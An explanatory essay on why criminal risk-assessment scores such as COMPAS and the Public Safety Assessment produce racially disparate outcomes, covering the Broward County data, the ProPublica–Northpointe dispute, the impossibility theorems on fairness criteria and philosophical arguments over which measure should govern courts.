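# Why Criminal Risk-Assessment Algorithms Produce Racially Disparate Outcomes

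## What the scores are and what was found in Broward County

A criminal risk-assessment tool is a formula or model that turns facts about a defendant into a score for the chance of a future event, usually a new arrest or a missed court date. US courts use these scores mainly at bail, when a judge decides whether an arrested person waits for trial at home or in jail. Parole boards use them when considering a prisoner's release, and some states give them to judges at sentencing. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) listed nine such states, including Arizona, Virginia and Wisconsin.

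The tools do not take race as an input, but Black defendants tend to receive higher scores than white defendants, and researchers disagree about why. Much of their argument goes back to data from Broward County, Florida, which ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, released in May 2016 with its audit of COMPAS, a commercial tool used there. The economist Matias Barenstein, who corrected the data, thinks they may be the most widely used dataset in research on algorithmic fairness.

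Scoring defendants is older than the software. *Validation of the COMPAS Risk Assessment Classification Instrument* (Blomberg, Bales and colleagues, 2010) traces pretrial scoring to 1961, when the Vera Institute's Manhattan Bail Project rated defendants on their community ties, employment, education and criminal record. Without such ratings, judges usually relied on their own best guess. The American Bar Association later recommended standardised criteria, partly because judges often had incomplete information and research had found racial and ethnic disparities in their release decisions. A racial gap in the scores is therefore not enough to show whether courts would do better without them.

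### From past cases to a decision

Developers start building a risk-assessment tool with past cases that have known outcomes. The philanthropy Arnold Ventures developed the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a free tool, from about 750,000 cases in roughly 300 jurisdictions, according to *About the Public Safety Assessment*, a guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research, which helps courts adopt the PSA. *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment* notes that most earlier pretrial tools were based on records from a single county.

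The developers then choose a label, the recorded outcome the model learns to predict. A court would like to know who will commit a crime, but no database holds that information because many crimes never come to the attention of the police. Developers therefore use a stand-in, called a proxy label, which is nearly always an arrest or a conviction. Arrest data can also be incomplete. Stanford Law School's *COMPAS PRRS II Factsheet* (2019) describes a COMPAS pretrial scale built in 2009 and 2010 on cases from Kent County, and warns that some defendants' felonies outside the county may have gone undetected.

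Inputs come next. For the Kent County scale the researchers used what they called "subject matter knowledge" to pick 38 candidate variables from the full COMPAS assessment. A statistical procedure can then find the weights. A common one is logistic regression, which fits an equation of this form to the past cases:

log(p / (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the chance of the label, say a new arrest. Each x is an input, such as 1 for a defendant with a pending charge and 0 for one without. Each b is a weight, and the procedure picks the weights that best fit the past cases. A weight of 0.7 means that the input roughly doubles the odds of a new arrest when the other inputs stay the same. Developers can round the weights to whole points so that a clerk can calculate the score by hand. The PSA's points seem to have been set this way, according to *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi,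 2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms.

A new defendant's score is the sum of their points. Someone must also set a threshold, the score above which the court treats a person as high risk, or two thresholds if the tool sorts people into low, moderate and high. A lower threshold flags more of the people who will be arrested again, but also more of those who will not. Statistics alone cannot settle where to set it, because the choice depends on how bad a court thinks each kind of mistake is. The court or the legislature may then attach a recommendation to each risk level, such as release without money bail. The judge makes the decision, and one that departs from the recommendation is called an override.

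Dyevre and Shahvaroughi found that most tools in use rely on older actuarial methods, like those insurers use to price car policies, rather than artificial intelligence in the current sense. They could identify only one working example of advanced machine learning, a system at the Pennsylvania Board of Probation and Parole that combines many decision trees. The tools' predictions are only moderately good. Researchers usually measure them by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen person who has the outcome also has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who does not. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect prediction gives 1. One systematic review of six pretrial tools, including COMPAS and the PSA, found values between 0.64 and 0.73.

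### Scoring a defendant in Kentucky

Kentucky has scored defendants before trial since 1976. The table below gives the points its tool assigned from March 2011 to July 2013, as reproduced in *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025), an article on the economist Alex Albright's bail research.

| Fact about the defendant | Points |
|---|---|
| No verified local address, or less than 12 months in the area | 2 |
| No verified, sufficient means of support | 1 |
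| Current charge is a Class A, B or C felony | 1 |
| New charge while another case is pending | 7 |
| Active warrant for failure to appear, or a prior failure to appear on a felony or misdemeanour | 2 |
| Prior failure to appear on a criminal traffic violation | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanour convictions | 2 |
| Prior felony convictions | 1 |
| Prior convictions for violent crime | 1 |
| History of drug or alcohol abuse | 2 |
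| Prior conviction for felony escape | 3 |
| On probation or parole from a felony conviction | 1 |

A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high.

For example, suppose police arrest a man who already has a case pending (7 points). He once missed a court date in a misdemeanour case (2), has misdemeanour convictions (2), and moved to the area eight months ago (2). His total is 13, the top of the moderate band. If he also could not show a sufficient means of support, he would have 14 points and count as high risk.

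More than half of his points come from the pending case, an accusation no court has yet tested. Misdemeanour convictions add 2 points and felony convictions add 1, so the points do not simply follow the seriousness of a record. Kentucky's judges saw only the band, not the number. Scores of 6 and 13 fell in the same band, but 14 fell in a different one. The cutoff between 13 and 14 mattered more from June 2011, because a new state law recommended release without money bail for everyone below it, though the judge could still decide otherwise.

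### The Public Safety Assessment and COMPAS

Kentucky has since adopted the PSA, as have Arizona, New Jersey, Utah and many counties elsewhere. The PSA's nine factors cover age, the current charge, past convictions, past failures to appear and past sentences to incarceration. It gives separate scores from 1 to 6 for failure to appear and for a new arrest, plus a yes-or-no flag for a new violent arrest, whereas Kentucky's old table produced one total. In most jurisdictions staff fill in the factors from local databases, according to Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Pretrial Readiness*.

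Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020) provides point tables that can be used to score the man in the example. Suppose he is 30, missed his court date within the past two years, and has no violent charge or conviction and no past sentence to incarceration. On the scale for risk of a new arrest, he gets 3 points for the pending charge, 1 for the misdemeanour convictions and 1 for the missed date. Those 5 points convert to a score of 4 out of 6. If he were 22, his age would add 2 points and his score would be 5. His recent move, which added 2 points in Kentucky, does not count. The PSA does not include recommendations. Each jurisdiction writes its own matrix matching scores to conditions of release, so the same score can lead to different advice in different counties.

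COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. Northpointe, a company now called equivant, developed it in 1998 and sells it to jails, courts, and probation and prison agencies. It collects far more information than the PSA. About a third of the information comes from official records, a third from questions that defendants answer themselves, and a third from a scripted interview, according to Blomberg and colleagues. Most of those answers are used to plan treatment and supervision, not to calculate the risk score. A 2018 article in *Science Advances* said the score used 137 inputs, but equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances* put the number at six. Outsiders have trouble checking such statements because the company publishes only limited documentation of the formula.

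The company has disclosed how it converts a raw score into a number from 1 to 10. Northpointe's *Practitioners Guide to COMPAS* (2012) describes the general recidivism scale as a linear equation, whose results ranged from −2.84 to 1.87 in a comparison group of 7,381 offenders. The company ranked that group by raw score and divided it into ten roughly equal parts, called deciles. Raw scores up to −0.40 fall in deciles 1 to 4, or "low", and scores above 0.20 fall in deciles 8 to 10, or "high". A COMPAS score is therefore a rank relative to the comparison group. A 7 means that about 60% of that group had lower raw scores, not that the person has a 70% chance of a new arrest. The same person could get a different number with a different comparison group.

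Broward County used the scores mainly to decide whom to release before trial. When Blomberg and colleagues tested COMPAS for the county sheriff in 2010, they found no earlier research on whether it predicted missed court dates or new arrests among people awaiting trial.

### The ProPublica audit

ProPublica obtained the scores of all 18,610 people whom Broward County assessed with COMPAS in 2013 and 2014, and kept the 11,757 who were at the pretrial stage. Its journalists matched each person to the county's criminal records by name and date of birth (Larson, Mattu and colleagues, 2016, *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*). They found wrong matches in 3.75% of a random sample of 400 cases. They counted a new arrest within two years of the assessment as recidivism, which matched the period Northpointe's guide gave for the score. They left out traffic tickets, some municipal violations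 and arrests for missing court. For the main comparison, they used 7,214 people and counted anyone with a score of 5 or more, where "medium" begins, as flagged.

| | Black defendants | White defendants | All defendants |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 | 2,681 |
| No new arrest, flagged | 805 | 349 | 1,282 |
| New arrest, not flagged | 532 | 461 | 1,216 |
| New arrest, flagged | 1,369 | 505 | 2,035 |
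| Total | 3,696 | 2,454 | 7,214 |
| Base rate of rearrest | 51% | 39% | 45% |
| Share flagged | 59% | 35% | 46% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% | 32% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% | 37% |
| Share of flagged people with a new arrest | 63% | 59% | 61% |
| Share of unflagged people with a new arrest | 35% | 29% | 31% |

All the percentages come from the same few counts but differ in which people the denominator includes. Most of the dispute is about which people it should include.

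The base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome, in this case rearrest. Among Black defendants it was 51% (1,901 of 3,696). The false positive rate is the share of people with no new arrest whom the tool had flagged. It was 45% for Black defendants (805 of 1,795) and 23% for white defendants (349 of 1,488), so among people who were not rearrested, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have been flagged. The false negative rate is the share of people with a new arrest whom the tool had placed in the low band. It was 28% for Black defendants (532 of 1,901) and 48% for white defendants (461 of 966). The tool would have error-rate balance if each rate were the same for both groups, but in Broward County neither was.

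The denominators are easy to confuse. In its later reply to the company, ProPublica wrote that 45% of higher-risk Black defendants "were misclassified". But 45% is the share of Black defendants without a new arrest who had been flagged as higher risk. Among all Black defendants with that flag, 37% had no new arrest.

A flag can be called "false" even when the estimate behind it was sound. Someone with a 60% chance of a new arrest also has a 40% chance of none, so the lack of an arrest doesn't show that the estimate was wrong. The error arises when a court reads the flag as a prediction about that one person, though this distinction may matter little to someone who stays in jail because of the flag.

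The separate COMPAS score for violence showed the same racial pattern, but its predictions were much weaker. Its false positive rates were 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants, and its false negative rates were 38% and 63%, respectively. Only one in five people it flagged were arrested for a new violent crime within two years.

### Northpointe's reply

Northpointe (now equivant) rejected the finding of bias. Its *Response to ProPublica* argued that the journalists had chosen statistics that ignored the two groups' different base rates, and that the right statistics showed the tool was equally accurate for both. The company looked at how often defendants flagged "high" had a new arrest, because a judge sees the flag without knowing who will be rearrested. The share was 63% for Black defendants and 59% for white defendants. A tool has predictive parity when these shares are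 equal, and Northpointe regarded them as close enough. Larson and colleagues had reported the same two figures, so nobody disputed the arithmetic.

A related standard, calibration within groups, applies to every score and not just to the two sides of a threshold. It requires that people with the same score have the outcome at the same rate, whichever group they belong to. COMPAS came close to meeting this standard. Larson and colleagues found that Black defendants were rearrested at a slightly higher rate than white defendants in every risk category, so by this standard the tool was, if anything, a little lenient towards Black defendants. The tool also ranked people about equally well within each group, putting a random pair of defendants of the same race in the right order about 62% of the time.

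Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016), in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, sided with Northpointe and concluded that ProPublica had failed to show racial bias in COMPAS. Northpointe argued that the unequal error rates were "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups with different distributions of scores.

ProPublica answered each of the technical objections. Northpointe had complained that combining "medium" and "high" scores inflated the false positive rates. ProPublica replied that, according to the company's own manual, supervision agencies take more interest in both bands than in low scores. It also recalculated the rates counting only scores of 8 to 10 as flags, and they fell to 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants. ProPublica called this disparity starker. The ratio between the rates did rise, from about two to about three,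 but the gap shrank from 21 percentage points to 11. The disparity remains by either measure, and the choice of threshold does little to explain it.

Another of ProPublica's answers relied on likelihood ratios, which divide the share flagged among people with a new arrest by the share flagged among people without one. The ratio was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants. ProPublica took this to mean that a white defendant with a higher score was more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with a higher score, but its own table shows that 59% of flagged white defendants and 63% of flagged Black defendants had a new arrest. A likelihood ratio measures how much a flag raises the odds above the group's starting odds. White defendants started at odds of 0.65 (966 with a new arrest to 1,488 without), and multiplying by 2.23 gives 1.45. Black defendants started at 1.06, and multiplying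 by 1.61 gives 1.70. The flag was more informative about white defendants, but flagged Black defendants still had a higher rate of rearrest because their group started at higher odds.

### An error in the data

Both sides had meanwhile been using a faulty dataset, as Barenstein (2019) found in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*. The criminal records ended on 1 April 2016, so only people assessed by 1 April 2014 could be followed for a full two years. ProPublica dropped people assessed after that date if they had no new arrest but kept them if they had one. This wrongly kept 998 people in the data, all of them with a new arrest, and raised the two-year rearrest rate from 36.2% to 45.1%.

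| | Black, published | Black, corrected | White, published | White, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate of rearrest | 51% | 43% | 39% | 30% |
| False positive rate | 44.8% | 44.8% | 23.5% | 23.5% |
| False negative rate | 28.0% | 27.9% | 47.7% | 48.8% |
| Share of flagged people with a new arrest | 63% | 55% | 59% | 49% |

The correction cannot change the false positive rates, because they involve only people without a new arrest and it removes none of those people. It could have changed the false negative rates but barely did, since the 998 people removed had nearly the same mix of scores as the others with a new arrest. ProPublica's main finding therefore still holds. Northpointe's figures change more. On the corrected data, 48% of all flagged people had no new arrest, and the racial gap in the measure the company preferred grows from 4 points to 6. Barenstein observes that neither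 Northpointe nor Flores and colleagues caught the error when they reanalysed the data.

*It's COMPASlicated* (2021) warns that pretrial datasets like this one can contain many measurement biases and errors, and that researchers often use the datasets as benchmarks without considering how the criminal justice system produced them.

### Four meanings of "disparity"

Part of the dispute is about what "disparity" means. Writers use the word for at least four different things, and evidence about one is often not evidence about the others.

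The simplest disparity is a gap in the scores themselves. In Broward County, 59% of Black defendants and 35% of white defendants were flagged. White defendants' scores clustered at the low end, while Black defendants' scores were spread evenly from 1 to 10. The gap is not unique to COMPAS. A study of about 34,000 federal offenders, cited by Larson and colleagues, found that Black offenders had a higher average score on the federal courts' own tool, but it did not attribute the difference to bias. Nobody in the debate denies such gaps, but they do not show whether the groups also differ in the outcome.

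ProPublica's headline finding was a gap in error rates. This measure takes the outcome into account, but it also depends on the threshold. Changing the threshold moves the rates from 45% and 23% to 16% and 5%.

One can also compare scores without a threshold, among people with the same outcome. A tool has balance for the negative class if the average score among people with no new arrest is equal across groups, and balance for the positive class if the same is true among people with a new arrest. (For a tool whose only scores are 0 and 1, the average in the negative class is the false positive rate.) ProPublica attempted a more demanding comparison of this type, holding constant whether a person had a new arrest, along with prior offences, sex, the seriousness of the charge and age in three broad bands. It found Black defendants 45% more likely than white defendants to receive a medium or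 high score.

The 45% figure is weaker evidence than it seems that the formula itself uses race. If the formula does not use race, a comparison that held every input exactly constant would find no racial gap, so any remaining gap must come from inputs that the comparison left out or measured coarsely. Age is an obvious candidate. It was the strongest predictor of a higher score, but the comparison put everyone from 25 to 45 in one band, and Black defendants in American criminal data tend to be younger than white ones. Age differences within the bands may therefore account for some of the 45%. The "true outcome" is also based on arrest records, which may not match the crimes people committed.

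The remaining kind of disparity is in court decisions about who goes home, who pays bail and who stays in jail, which ProPublica's comparison did not measure. A gap in scores may lead to an equal or smaller gap in jailing, or judges may widen it by overriding the scores. Kentucky's 2011 law changed bail decisions without changing the scoring table.

### The competing explanations

There are five proposed explanations for these disparities, and several could be right at once. The first is mathematical, because Chouldechova (2016), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, and others proved that an imperfect score cannot satisfy both sides' measures when base rates differ. Other researchers think the scores mostly reflect a real difference between the groups in how often people are rearrested. A third explanation is that the label is flawed, because an arrest reflects what the police did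 as well as what the defendant did. A fourth is that the tools rely on distorted records, since past policing shapes criminal histories and detention hides what some defendants would have done if released. The fifth is that the disparities come from judges' decisions about which scores to follow and which defendants to make an exception for.

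## Why fairness definitions conflict

ProPublica and Northpointe drew opposite conclusions from figures that neither disputed. This kind of conflict was mathematically unavoidable. If two groups have different rearrest rates, a score that makes mistakes cannot have both predictive parity and error-rate balance, whatever its inputs.

### The arithmetic of a flag

In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova reduced the conflict to one equation, which follows from the definitions of the rates. In a group of N people, p is the share who have a new arrest. FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates, and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of flagged people who have a new arrest.

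The group contains pN people with a new arrest. The tool flags all of them except the false negatives, so it correctly flags pN × (1 − FNR) people.

There are (1 − PPV)/PPV incorrect flags for every correct one. If PPV is 0.6, for instance, 4 flags are wrong for every 6 that are right. Multiplying this ratio by the number of correct flags gives the number of incorrect flags.

The false positive rate is the number of incorrect flags divided by the (1 − p)N people with no new arrest. N cancels out, which leaves:

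FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR)

The factor p/(1 − p) is the group's odds of rearrest. If a tool has the same PPV and false negative rate in two groups, only the odds can differ on the right-hand side, so the group with the higher odds must have the higher false positive rate.

The table applies the equation to two groups of 1,000 people, both with a PPV of 0.6 and a false negative rate of 0.4.

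| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of rearrest | 50% | 40% |
| People with a new arrest | 500 | 400 |
| Correct flags | 300 | 240 |
| Incorrect flags | 200 | 160 |
| People with no new arrest | 500 | 600 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 26.7% |

In both groups, the tool flags 60% of the people who will be arrested again, and 60% of its flags are correct. But group A has more incorrect flags than group B and fewer people who will not be arrested again, so its false positive rate, the share of those people who are flagged, is higher.

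Chouldechova also worked out how the gap in false positive rates affects punishment. If every flag adds the same penalty, the average penalty for people with no new arrest differs between the two groups by the added penalty multiplied by the gap. For example, if a flag means 30 more days in jail, people in group A with no new arrest would spend 4 days longer in jail, on average, than their counterparts in group B.

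A designer who wants to close the gap has to give up something else. One option is to keep PPV at 0.6 and flag fewer people in group A until its false positive rate falls to 26.7%. The equation then requires a false negative rate of 60% in group A, so the tool would miss 300 instead of 200 of the 500 people with a new arrest. Chouldechova did the same calculation for Broward County and found that the false negative rate for Black defendants would have to rise to about 70%.

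The other option is to let PPV differ. If group A had group B's false positive rate of 26.7% and false negative rate of 40%, 69% of its flags would be correct, compared with 60% in group B. A flag would then be stronger evidence about a member of group A, and a judge who knew this would have a reason to treat flagged people differently by group. Chouldechova thinks this option may be preferable in some cases, and suggests using different thresholds for the two groups as one way to do this.

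### The theorem for scores

The equation is about flags, but Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016) proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* that giving judges the full score instead does not avoid the conflict. They considered scores meant as probabilities and set three conditions: calibration within groups, balance for the negative class and balance for the positive class. Calibration here also requires each score to match the actual rate, so in each group, 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 must have the outcome.

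They proved that a score can meet all three conditions only if the two groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction.

The proof starts by adding up the scores. If 100 people have a calibrated score of 0.3, their scores add up to 30, and 30 of them have a new arrest. The same is true at every other score, so a group's total score equals its number of people with a new arrest, and its average score equals its base rate, p. Now let x be the average score of people with no new arrest and y the average score of people with one. The group's average is also (1 − p)x + py. Setting the two averages equal and rearranging gives:

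x = [p/(1 − p)] × (1 − y)

The balance conditions require x and y to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, so do the odds p/(1 − p), and the same x and y can satisfy the equation for both groups only if y is 1 and x is 0. This requires perfect prediction, with a score of 1 for everyone who will have a new arrest and 0 for everyone else. If the base rates are equal, both groups have the same equation and the conflict disappears.

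For example, suppose a calibrated score takes only the values 0.2 and 0.8. In one group of 1,000 people, half score 0.8. Of those 500, 400 are rearrested and 100 are not. Of the 500 who score 0.2, 100 are rearrested and 400 are not. The average score among people who are not rearrested is therefore (100 × 0.8 + 400 × 0.2)/500, or 0.32. In the other group of 1,000, only a quarter score 0.8, and the same calculation gives (50 × 0.8 + 600 × 0.2)/650, or 0.246. Among people who are rearrested, the average is 0.68 in the first group and 0.54 in the second. A score of 0.8 means the same chance of rearrest in both groups, but both balance conditions fail because these averages differ between the groups.

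Better data would not remove the conflict unless they made prediction perfect. Kleinberg and colleagues proved their theorem for a designer who already knows the exact chance of the outcome for every combination of recorded facts. The theorem holds even if the designer uses race as an input, and it also applies to probability estimates that judges make without a tool. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a score can come close to meeting all three conditions only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect.

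When base rates are equal, a score can meet all three conditions, but it does not necessarily do so. Kleinberg and colleagues show that it is possible by giving everyone the same score, equal to the shared base rate. This score is perfectly balanced but doesn't help in deciding whom to release. A more informative score can still have unequal error rates even when base rates are equal, as an example below shows.

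### How much of the disparity this explains

The result explains why Northpointe could not have removed the disparity by adjusting the formula while keeping predictive parity, but it does not determine the size of the gap. In Broward County, the false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants, and Chouldechova's equation splits that ratio into three factors. The largest, 1.63, comes from the difference in base rates, because Black defendants had higher odds of rearrest. Flagged Black defendants were also rearrested slightly more often than flagged white defendants, which contributes 0.85, and Black defendants' lower false negative rate contributes 1.38.

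This arithmetic split does not identify causes. For example, each group's false negative rate depends on where the threshold falls in that group's range of scores, and those ranges differ partly because the groups' rearrest rates differ.

Chouldechova also found that the gap persisted among defendants with few prior offences, including those charged only with misdemeanours. Among all defendants with no new arrest, the odds of a flag were 2.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Adjusting for age, sex, prior offences and the seriousness of the charge reduced the ratio to 1.7.

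The theorem holds whether base rates differ because of behaviour, policing or clerical error, so it cannot explain why Black defendants in Broward County had more new arrests. It also cannot show that arrest is a sound measure of crime. Chouldechova warned that if police catch offenders from one group more often, fairness tests based on arrests may mislead. If the two groups offended at equal rates, the conflict would remain for predictions of arrest, but the theorem would no longer rule out a score that predicted crime fairly by all three standards.

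The theorem also doesn't establish which measure matters, and Kleinberg and colleagues expressly declined to recommend one. Green and Hu, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, argue that calling the result an impossibility of fairness is "mistaking the map for the territory". If one of the measures has nothing to do with fairness, failing it is not a moral loss, so there is no dilemma.

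### The case against equal false positive rates

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that this is true of equal false positive rates. The argument relies on an example in which a teacher grades papers from two discussion sections. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B. In section 2, 10 deserve an A and 20 deserve a B. The teacher uses the same rubric for both, and in each section one in five of the Bs given is a mistake.

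The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1, 2 of them wrongly, and 20 Bs in section 2, 4 of them wrongly. In section 1, 10% of the students who deserved an A got a B, compared with 40% in section 2. One of the four students wrongly given a B in section 2 complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade and wishes he had been in section 1. Long answers that he has no reason to wish this, because the teacher would have used the same rubric on his paper there, and a B has the same one-in-five chance of being wrong in either section. In Long's view, the student can complain about the mistake, but not that the teacher was unfair to his section.

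Long also argues that equalizing false positive rates with a calibrated score would require a court to detain some white defendants while releasing Black defendants with the same risk of rearrest. This would put fewer Black defendants in jail, which may make the policy attractive. But if a government used the same scores to give money to people at high risk of rearrest, equal false positive rates would require a higher threshold for Black applicants. Some of them would then get nothing while white applicants with the same risk were paid.

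Long argues that fairness depends on whether the threshold gives proper weight to each kind of mistake. In the simplest version, a court should detain someone if the chance of rearrest is greater than C/(C + D), where C is the harm of detaining someone needlessly and D is the harm of releasing someone who is then rearrested. If the two harms are equal, the threshold is 50%. If needless detention is twice as bad, the threshold is 67%. Long accepts that the threshold could differ by race if detention does more harm to Black defendants and their communities, but the extra harm, not the base rate, would then justify the difference.

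On this view, calibration matters because a miscalibrated score hides a double standard. Suppose a score of 8 meant an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants and 60% for Black defendants. A judge who detained everyone with an 8 would unknowingly detain Black defendants at a lower risk than white defendants.

The grading example is weaker when applied to race. The student's paper would be the same in either section, but a Black defendant who had grown up white might have had fewer encounters with the police and a shorter record, so he may have reason to prefer the other group's position. Long partly agrees, saying that biased policing probably makes the scores miscalibrated as predictions of crime and that courts should correct for this. But the problem is in the label, and equalising false positive rates would not necessarily correct it by the right amount.

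*Fairness Interventions in Classification* (2024) defends error-rate balance against Long. It points out that equal calibration does not guarantee equal treatment once someone applies a threshold, especially if the two groups' scores overlap on only part of the scale. It also argues that predictive parity, which it interprets Long as requiring, is neither necessary nor sufficient for fairness.

### Coins in two rooms

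*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden, 2021) goes further than Long and tests eleven proposed criteria against an imaginary case. Each person gets a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and is randomly assigned to room A or room B. An algorithm uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. Hedden regards this algorithm as perfectly fair because it ignores the rooms and uses the only relevant fact, and because no other method could be expected to predict better.

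Each person has one coin, labelled with its predicted probability of landing heads. In room A, 12 people have coins labelled 0.75 and 8 have coins labelled 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins labelled 0.6 and 10 have coins labelled 0.4. If the coins land heads at exactly the labelled rates, 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
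| Average score, people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score, people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| Share of heads predictions that are correct | 75% | 60% |

The algorithm fails ten of the eleven criteria and passes only calibration within groups. Hedden concludes that none of those ten is necessary for fairness. They include both ProPublica's measure and predictive parity, which Northpointe used in its defence.

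The rooms also complicate the mathematical explanation of the disparity, because they have the same base rate but different error rates. An algorithm makes more mistakes when the coins are close to 0.5, as in room B, than when they are far from it, as in room A. Long states as a rule that a calibrated score with a single threshold gives the group with the higher base rate the higher false positive rate. This is usually true, but not always. If four more people with 0.75 coins joined room A, its base rate would rise to 54%, above room B's, but its false positive rate would be 36%, still below room B's 40%.

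Several critics question how much a case about coins can show about race. In a response to Hedden, summarised in *People are not coins* (Hertweck, 2023), Hertweck and three colleagues argue that morally different kinds of prediction call for different fairness constraints. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lazar and Stone argue that a history of injustice can give people reasons to care about unequal performance that would not apply to arbitrary groups. They consider a model unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably burdening others.

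Hedden agrees that the example is unrealistic, since rooms have no history of oppression and do not affect how coins land. But a criterion that is necessary for fairness must hold in every fair case, so one counterexample is enough to reject it. This argument works against the claim that fairness always requires equal error rates. It is weaker against the narrower claim that courts should care about unequal error rates between races in the United States, which is all that most critics of COMPAS need.

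*Does calibration mean what they say it means* (Hu, 2024) argues that a calibrated score can mean different things for different people, because everyone belongs to many groups at once. This contradicts a common defense of calibration, that it ensures a score "means the same thing" for everyone. Suppose that, in each race, half the people with a score of 0.5 are under 25 and have a 60% chance of rearrest, while the older half have a 40% chance. The score is calibrated by race but not by age. Only a perfect predictor would be calibrated for every possible group, so someone still has to decide which groups to calibrate for.

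### Error rates as a warning sign

Hellman (2020) argues in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* that predictive parity concerns what a judge should believe about someone with a given score, whereas fairness is usually about how to act. A juror who is 75% sure that a man threw a punch should find him liable in a civil case but acquit him in a criminal one. The belief is the same, but the verdicts differ because convicting an innocent person is a much worse mistake than holding one liable for damages.

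Hellman therefore uses the ratio of the false positive rate to the false negative rate as a sign of how a system weighs the two kinds of mistake. In Broward County this ratio was about 1.6 for Black defendants and 0.5 for white defendants. The court system seems to have treated releasing a dangerous person as the worse mistake when the defendant was Black, and jailing a harmless person as the worse mistake when the defendant was white.

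Hellman accepts that this appearance can mislead. Even if a court applies the same standard of evidence to everyone, the ratio will usually differ between groups with different base rates. An unequal ratio is therefore a reason for suspicion, not proof of unfairness. It gives officials a reason to spend money checking whether the records are accurate, and to ask whether an accurate score would compound an earlier injustice. For instance, if Black defendants left school early because their schools were bad, and the tool counts leaving school early as a risk factor, the court would be using one injustice to justify further harm.

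But officials could see the different base rates without calculating any error ratios, and the base rates alone would justify the same checks. Hellman answers that error ratios show how those differences affect people, which makes it more important to get the data right. That is a reasonable argument for publishing the ratios, but they add little evidence about whether the tool is at fault.

The legal scholar Aziz Huq thinks the comparison should include people the tool never scores. Much violent crime is between people of the same race, so detaining dangerous Black defendants may protect Black victims, and Huq would ask whether the benefits to Black people as a whole outweigh the costs. Hellman prefers the narrower comparison between Black and white people who are scored. Under Huq's approach, a benefit to a potential victim could make up for jailing someone who would have harmed nobody.

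### What the disagreement turns on

Much of the dispute is about what justifies detaining someone. Loi, Herlitz and Heidari propose that people who are equal in the features that justify unequal outcomes should have equal prospects of benefit or harm from a decision, whatever their race. If the justifying feature is what a person will do, two people who will not reoffend should face the same chance of detention, which supports equal false positive rates. If it is the risk a court can estimate from the evidence, two people with the same estimated risk should face the same chance, which supports calibration and a single threshold.

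Long's side has the stronger argument about the individual decision. A judge cannot know who will reoffend, so the judge cannot directly follow a rule that treats future non-offenders alike. The judge can only change the thresholds, which means treating people with the same estimated risk differently. But legislators choose a policy for thousands of people, and they can know in advance that its mistakes will fall more heavily on one group. They may reasonably count that against the policy even if no single decision under it is unfair. Long similarly allows that high false positive rates may do cumulative damage to a community and justify a higher threshold there.

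Beigang (2023), in *Reconciling algorithmic fairness criteria*, tries to satisfy both sides by comparing matched people who differ in race but are otherwise alike. Matched groups would tend to have similar base rates, so the theorem would be less of an obstacle. But deciding what to match is difficult. If being Black makes someone more likely to be poor or to have an arrest record, matching on income and arrests removes part of the disadvantage the comparison was meant to detect.

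### Who should choose the measure

No redesign of the formula can satisfy every fairness measure, so someone must explicitly choose among them. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) assigns that choice to "practitioners", who should base it on context. That is too vague for courts. A company that sells a tool has an interest in choosing a measure the tool passes, and a data scientist has no special authority to decide how many people a county should jail needlessly to prevent one new arrest.

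The choice between fairness definitions should belong to the legislature, or to the court system where the law leaves such rules to it. These bodies already decide what a score leads to, as Kentucky's legislature did in 2011, and the public can hold them to account. They should hear from defendants and crime victims before deciding, because the choice determines which of them is harmed by mistakes. Developers can report which combinations of error rates are achievable. If no one chooses, a developer who fits the best model to past cases will usually end up close to calibration, with unequal error rates.

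A useful rule would specify the outcome, the measure and the largest acceptable gap between groups. It should allow some gap because no real tool meets any standard exactly. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) proposes measuring how far a tool departs from calibration. The measure takes the difference between two groups' outcome rates at each score and gives more weight to scores that are common in both groups. A legislature could set a limit on that number instead of treating calibration as a yes-or-no question.

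The arguments above support requiring calibration by race, setting the threshold openly according to the harm of each kind of mistake, and publishing error rates for each group. A large gap in error rates would then lead to an investigation of the label and the records, not an automatic change to the scores. Long, Hedden and Hellman could probably all accept this, because all three treat such a gap as possible evidence of a problem. They would be more likely to disagree if the investigation found the records accurate but traced the difference in rearrest rates to past injustice. Hellman would then hesitate to use the score. Hedden would first look for remedies outside the algorithm, such as reparations or criminal justice reform, but concedes that these may be politically impossible and that there is sometimes good reason to change or abandon even a fair algorithm.

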